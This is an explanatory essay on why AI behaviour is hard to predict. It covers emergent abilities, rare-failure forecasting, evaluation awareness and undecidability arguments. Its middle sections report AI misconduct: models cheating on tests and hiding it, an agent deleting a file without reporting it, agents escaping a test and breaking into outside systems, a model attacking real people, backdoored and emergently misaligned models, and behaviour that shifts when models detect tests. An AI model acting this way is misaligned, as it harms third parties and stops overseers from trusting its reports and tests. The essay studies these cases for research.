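In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly, and called them emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their definition: an ability is emergent if models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then perform well above chance. Their examples included multi-step reasoning and translation. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the answers.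 All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, as the last column of the table shows. When they used scores that gave partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

This explains many of the jumps well, but it is less reassuring about prediction than it seems. The lender needs complete answers, and the share of answers that are completely correct does jump, whatever the cause. To predict that jump, a forecaster has to know that the task has about 30 steps, that the mistakes are roughly independent, and how accuracy per step will change as the loss falls. People usually work out which smooth measure to plot only after a model has acquired the ability.

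### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Some later studies found jumps even with smooth scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models' exam scores with their loss at intermediate points in training. They scored the exams by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. On all three measures, performance improved noticeably only once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

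Thresholds of this kind could make forecasting easier, because a developer that can predict its next model's loss can predict whether the model will cross a threshold that other models have already crossed. But nobody knows where the threshold for a new ability is until some model has reached it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes Schaeffer and colleagues' account. It points to tasks where performance still jumps, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, and it criticises their test for emergence. That test divides a model family's total improvement by the median improvement from one size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. This is too low to count as emergence, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before it.

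Chance in training can also affect a model's abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to do addition many times, changing only the random seed. The results fell into two clusters, even with a smooth measure of error. In such cases, making a model larger may mainly raise its chance of landing in the more successful cluster. A forecaster could then predict the odds of success but not the result of a single, very expensive training run.

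*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several smooth measures, including the length and variety of the words a model used. The models were small, so the result may not carry over to large ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' view that supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

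The dispute was still open in late 2026. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, but comparing two releases can't show whether this was a jump in Wei and colleagues' sense or a large step along a smooth curve.

### Predicting success on a single task

A more practical approach is to predict whether an existing model will succeed at a particular task. Some of the researchers who used the example of the self-driving car that does badly in fog later developed a general method for doing this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, sets out 18 scales for what a task demands, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other people's minds. *Scales++* (2025) describes how GPT-4o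 uses a written rubric to rate each task from 0 to 5 on every scale.

The method then works in three steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of rated tasks and record where it succeeds. This gives an ability profile, which might show that the model usually copes with quantitative reasoning up to level 3 but not level 4.
2. Train a small separate program, called an assessor, to predict success from a task's ratings.
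3. Rate a new task and ask the assessor for the chance that the model will succeed.

If the task of reading Ana's bank statements were rated 4 for quantitative reasoning, the lender would have a specific reason to expect the model to make mistakes, even if its average score were excellent.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 kinds of task. Their assessor predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of the task, and its advantage was greatest on kinds of task and benchmarks it had not been trained on. Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, presents the method as a way to forecast success on unfamiliar tasks and reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o.

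If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, an accuracy of 88% removes 40% of the errors from always predicting success. That would be useful to a lender choosing which files to send to a person. The ratings also depend on GPT-4o, which may not be able to judge the difficulty of problems that only much stronger models can solve. And the scales describe ability, but a model could have every skill it needs to assess Ana fairly and still follow an employee's note.

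### Emergent misalignment

One striking failure to predict a model's behaviour came in an experiment with computer code. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little more on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

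The fine-tuned model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. For instance, it argued that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, which is a fairer estimate because the results could not have influenced the choice of questions.

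People can easily exaggerate how much a result surprised them, so the team measured surprise before publishing. They gave other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. These ratings are much better evidence that the effect was unexpected than experts' later recollections, though they don't prove that nobody could have predicted it.

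In the same paper, training on the same code produced almost no misalignment when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Researchers at OpenAI later used sparse autoencoders to examine such models and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after the harmful training. Strengthening this feature made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. On this account, training that rewards one kind of malicious answer can strengthen a malicious character, because the model already learned to represent such characters from its training text.

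Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is partly predictable. A model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different training schedules, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well but was better aligned in general. They did not find a strong example.

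That is progress, but it came after Betley and colleagues had shown researchers what to look for. It matters because developers can cause similar effects by accident. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A lender that fine-tuned a model on its past loan decisions would therefore need to test much more than the model's loan decisions.

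### Failures too rare for a test

A model's worst behaviour may also be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Suppose the lender tries its model on 3,000 loan files and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the lender can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. It can't conclude much more. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million applications. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the lender would need about three million tests without a failure.

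Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. They called the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure it even when every answer in the test was safe, because they can calculate the probability that the model would write a particular harmful text without waiting for it to do so.

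To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues transformed the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, fitted a line to them, and extended the line to the number of prompts expected in use. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is 2/3.

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm (base 10) | Highest elicitation probability expected |
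|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure from the worst one. The forecast is that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that causes a failure about once in every 60 attempts. Low probabilities can also add up without any especially bad prompt. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

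In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and tested two Claude models and their base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

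The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50 (the simpler method's was 2.4, or a factor of about 250). If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average to produce this figure. A developer can't tell beforehand whether a forecast will be close or far off. Even so, a rough warning is more useful than a test with no failures, which many people would take as a sign of safety.

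The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in actual use. It also assumes that people trying to misuse a model don't adapt to its answers, though real attackers do.

### When the test differs from use

A test can be unrepresentative for ordinary reasons. The lender might test a model on neat English files and then use it on scanned letters, or test it without access to email and then add that access. Betley and colleagues created a more troubling case by training a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model was misaligned with the trigger and seemed normal without it, so a test that lacked the trigger would have missed the problem however many questions it included.

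If a model can recognise a test, the test itself can become the trigger. Recent figures suggest that this evaluation awareness is common. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. For the system card, the document that reports a new model's test results, investigators used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated tests. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results:

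| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this is a much weaker condition than Anthropic's, because a model can do so without acting on it.

cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and never when it acts on the belief that it is in a test. If it acts on that belief in 43% of tests, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.8%. If it acts on it in 96% of tests, the rate in the remaining 4% is 25%. The first correction is minor, but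 the second would change anyone's decision to release the model. On the other hand, a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test needs no correction at all.

Awareness doesn't always make a model behave better, either. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

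Developers have reason to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model thought nothing was real, because the same belief led to an attempt to attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results also show that developers can't rely on asking a model what it would do.

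Incidents of this kind changed at least one official forecast. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The ratings are judgements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the later model but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes".

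### What developers knew before testing

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model's results in alignment testing were poor. Compared with its predecessors, it was likelier to deceive people and to overstep its authority in order to finish a task.

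OpenAI seems to have had a better idea of what GPT-6.1 Astra could do than of how it would behave. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help. If OpenAI had also expected more deception, it probably would not have planned an October release. However, a release date isn't a formal forecast, and OpenAI may always have meant it to depend on the tests. The tests caught the problem before customers had the model, which supports testing each new version rather than assuming it will behave like the last one with more skill.

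Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker can be used to compare models, and one of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

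| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The next Astra model OpenAI released after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had the lowest rate. Knowing a model's developer helps a little with prediction, since the seven best results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google DeepMind's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the two Gemini 4 models in the table differ by a factor of more than two. Developers can forecast loss from a formula, but no public method comes close to forecasting these rates before a model exists.

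These averages can hide a concentrated problem, like the overall error rate in Hardt's name classifier example. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one of the 25 scenarios, and never in the others, would also average 0.8%.

Estimates of cheating also depend heavily on the test and on who checks the results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. InternetUA reports that in the same month a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

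*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating by AI models than earlier studies had. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the records from a well-known set of hacking exercises, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successes. The models looked up published solutions or read the answers from the test's own files. On average they passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so about 15% of all attempts ended in a dishonest pass, some 50 times NIST's rate. Predictions based on the earlier figures would have greatly underestimated how often these models cheated, though different models and conditions may account for part of the gap.

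Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating less than a developer might hope. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With these instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

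## Arguments that prediction has limits in principle

Better tests would improve forecasts of how often a model cheats, but several writers have argued that some predictions about AI are impossible however good the tests become. Their arguments range from mathematical proofs to reasoning about chess players, and how much each one rules out depends on its premises.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

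A computer program either finishes or runs forever. In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no checking program can tell which for every program and every input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program, called Contrary, that reads the text of another program and checks whether that program would finish if it read its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

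In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no checker can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

Lending software shows how the proof works. Suppose a regulator had a checker that could tell whether any program discriminates by race. Take any program T and any input I, and write lending software that does two things with each application:

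1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Refuse the applicant if they are black, and approve them otherwise.

If T finishes, the software goes on to step 2 and discriminates. If T runs forever, the software never decides about anyone, so it never discriminates. The regulator's checker would therefore reveal whether T finishes, which Turing proved no checker can always do. With small changes, the same construction works for any other behaviour. It doesn't work for facts about a program's text, such as whether the lender's code mentions postcodes, which a regulator can always check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies the theorem to advanced AI, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

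Kroll and colleagues used the theorem to argue that outsiders can't always work out what software does, even when it is disclosed. Combining code inspection with test runs doesn't remove this limit, so any method that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. But they also pointed out that people can establish specific facts about restricted kinds of program, especially if the designers planned for it. Engineers use such techniques to ensure that guidance software for aircraft and rockets never crashes.

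Inspection and testing also work better together. If inspecting the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test covers the class. For people who have never missed a payment, the score from Ana's lender depends only on income minus debt. Testing one such applicant whose income exceeds their debt by 18 therefore shows the score for all the others with the same difference.

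### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the same construction to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. If step 2 is an action that harms people, a checker for harm would again solve the halting problem. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any computer program and would take the state of the world as its input. They defined containing a superintelligence as stopping it whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, and concluded that nobody can guarantee this.

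The proof is sound, but this definition of containment is strict. A checker could block every action it cannot prove harmless. It would block some harmless actions and so fail the definition, but it would not let a harmful one through. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong.

The theorem is also compatible with a proof about any particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty using very simple machines with only five working states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, but there is still no method that works for machines of every size.

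Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, therefore recommend building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring the systems to stop after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected restricted programs because they thought an AI that could help with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, not part of their proof. However, the existence of provably aligned systems doesn't show that any of them would be as capable as a current language model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but argues that this gives no general guarantee for open-ended use.

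People already rely on software without such guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people open apps every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### How hard it is to verify a neural network

Most AI systems in use avoid the halting problem, because one pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps and developers limit how much text a model can write. In principle, someone could answer any question about such a system's outputs by trying every possible input, but the time required makes this difficult.

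Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero if their total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Each unit is therefore either off or on, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the whole network reduces to simple arithmetic. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete even if each layer has only four units. It also shows that if such a network's output is fed back in as its next input, with no limit on repetitions, the network can carry out any computation, so some questions about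 its behaviour are again undecidable.

The results are similar for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a particular output in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). The question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists often study. It is decidable for encoders that use limited-precision numbers, as real computers do, but in some cases the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

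These are worst cases, and verification programs do much better on many real networks. Katz and colleagues tested their program, *Reluplex* (2017), on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

Many current programs calculate a guaranteed range for the output and split the problem into smaller parts if the range is too wide. Suppose Ana's lender wants to prove that it approves everyone who has an income (I) between 30 and 70, a debt (D) of at most half their income and no missed payments. The score is 40 + I − D, and approval requires at least 50. A quick check combines the lowest income in the range with the highest debt, even though no applicant in this group can have both.

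| Incomes covered | Highest debt | Lowest score the check allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 | 35 | 35 | not proved, so split |
| 50 to 70 | 35 | 55 | proved |
| 30 to 50 | 25 | 45 | not proved, so split |
| 30 to 40 | 20 | 50 | proved |
| 40 to 50 | 25 | 55 | proved |

Three of the ranges cover every income and pass, so the claim holds for all these applicants, including those nobody tested. In a large network the number of splits can grow enormously, which makes the problem hard in practice as well as in theory.

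*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which verification programs checked, among other things, whether networks met safety constraints and whether an image classifier kept its answer when every pixel changed slightly. Each benchmark could take at most six hours, enough for 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

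Someone also has to write the property down as a condition on numbers. This is easy for a small change to a pixel, but nobody has a formula for "never deceives a customer". Kroll and colleagues point out that even when software provably meets its specification, people can argue about whether the specification matches what public policy requires.

### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut for predicting them. To find out what such a process will do after a million steps, someone has to work through the steps or do about as much work in some other way. By contrast, a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute is easy to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that we can tell which face it will show after 100 minutes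 without imagining 100 turns, because an even number of turns brings it back to heads.

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Even so, one such rule, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can.

Irreducibility is less of an obstacle to predicting AI than it sounds. Even if a lender's model is irreducible, the lender can run it on Ana's file before acting on the result, and run it again to check. Prediction is harder for an agent that works for weeks in the outside world, because to run it in advance, a developer would have to simulate the people and other software it will interact with.

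People also rarely need every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10²⁵ air molecules. The path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room remains predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar regularities in cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into larger "supercells", looked at them only every few steps, and searched for a simpler rule for the supercells that gave the same result as running the original automaton and grouping its cells afterwards. They found such rules even for some irreducible automata, and some of these rules were predictable.

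One regularity of this broad kind is that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power. But a coarse description is useful only if it includes what people care about. A lender might predict its model's yearly approval rate very accurately and still be unable to predict that the model would reject Ana's application.

### Predicting a better player

The mathematician Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that, contrary to the common view, a machine can do things its makers didn't put into it. Draughts programs of the time could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Wiener's argument was mostly about speed. People might eventually understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. In one example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum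 output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into a different problem when he tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The problem is that an author can't invent the thoughts of a far more intelligent character.

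Yudkowsky and others turned this into a general argument. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. You don't play that well, so you can't predict its moves exactly. The argument doesn't apply to a game like noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

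The limit applies only to prediction "without machine aid", as Arbital's page on *Vinge's Principle* notes. Even a weak player can find a chess program's next move by running a copy with the same settings and computing time.

Although people can't predict the moves, they can often predict who will win. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64% of the points in their games. The best programs at that time were rated above 3200, and the human champion, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2850. By the standard formula, a program with a 350-point advantage should take about 88% of the points.

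Arbital uses a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, to show that this is real knowledge. You write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect the games to go differently. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed and you should expect to do worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

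*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, because you know that your friend wants to get you there and can. A reader replied that this is unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C also makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The reply seems right, and it makes the point more useful, because it means that an observer can predict the result of any system, intelligent or not, that reliably corrects its course towards a known target.

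### When the goal is uncertain

Both predictions depend on knowing the target. If you don't know whether your friend is driving to the airport or the station, you can't predict where you will end up, even if you are confident in their driving.

Developers of advanced AI are often in this position. They know what they rewarded in training, but a model may have learned to pursue something slightly different. Suppose Ana's lender has an AI agent manage its loans and rewards it for keeping the recorded default rate low. The agent might choose borrowers more carefully, or it might keep extending repayment dates so that no loan counts as a default. If the agent is more capable, the lender can more easily predict that the recorded rate will fall, but not whether borrowers will repay. If the lender is wrong about the agent's goal, greater skill makes the bad outcome more likely.

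Some of an AI's behaviour is predictable even when its goals are uncertain. Arbital argues that someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, an AI with almost any ambitious goal would find money, computing power and continued operation useful, so developers can test whether a system seeks them. But this reasoning assumes that the system pursues a goal fairly consistently, and it doesn't predict what the system would do with the resources.

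### Yampolskiy's claim of unpredictability

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument from superior skill as a proof by contradiction. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as intelligent as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

Like the argument about Deep Blue, the proof doesn't rule out predicting decisions by running a copy of the system, because running a copy doesn't make a person more intelligent. The proof also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, but accepts that people may predict better than chance, foresee the overall outcome, and find coarse regularities like Israeli and Goldenfeld's.

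Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that AI can never be 100% safe. That doesn't follow, because safety may not depend on predicting specific actions. Nobody can predict all of Kasparov's moves, but the rules of chess ensure that each of his bishops stays on squares of one colour. Similarly, a lender that gives a model no means of moving money knows that the model won't move money directly, even without knowing which applicants it will approve. Such limits are only as good as the software that enforces them, and a very capable system might find a way around them. Perfect safety is also an odd standard, since no bank or aircraft meets it.

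### Is every explanation either incomplete or incomprehensible?

A companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), applies a similar argument to explanation. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that uses 100 facts about each mortgage applicant. Nobody could use an explanation that listed all 100 facts and every weight, but an explanation that listed only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy concludes that for some decisions of advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

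Yampolskiy supports this by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still recover each one. The same is true for strings of any length. If an explanation has to preserve everything relevant to the decision in a shorter form, some decisions will have no explanation.

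The counting correctly shows that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that any particular loan decision is one of them. The comparison also assumes that an accurate explanation must be complete. Saying that Ana would have got the loan with a debt of 10 leaves out most of the formula, but it is exactly true and she can understand it.

Most everyday explanations leave out details that the listener doesn't need. A mechanic who says that a car won't start because the battery is flat leaves out the chemistry of the battery and the design of the starter motor. The driver can work out what to replace without them. The explanation would be inadequate if it left out something that mattered to the driver's decision, such as a fault that will drain the new battery too. An engineer redesigning the car would need a more detailed explanation.

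Kroll and colleagues take the same approach to oversight. In a summary of their work, they suggest that overseers should decide what they need to learn about a computer system, and that designers should make sure they can learn it, even if parts of the system stay secret. One example is their cryptographic proof that a lender used the same rule for everyone. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

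Yampolskiy's dilemma is more serious when no small set of facts determines the decision. If each of the 100 facts moved the mortgage decision slightly, naming two of them could give the applicant a false idea of what to change. An honest lender would then say that no single factor was decisive, and might add one or two combinations of changes that it had checked by rerunning the model. The applicant may find this unsatisfying and reasonably ask why the lender chose such a model.

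Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligence might have reasons no human could follow, much as a small child can't follow an explanation of quantum physics. This may be true of some decisions, but as Yampolskiy accepts, following an explanation is often easier than finding it. A chess program can show that giving up its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a good player can verify this even if they couldn't have found the moves themselves. If people couldn't verify an explanation, they would have to trust it, and Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor a convincing lie to its listener.
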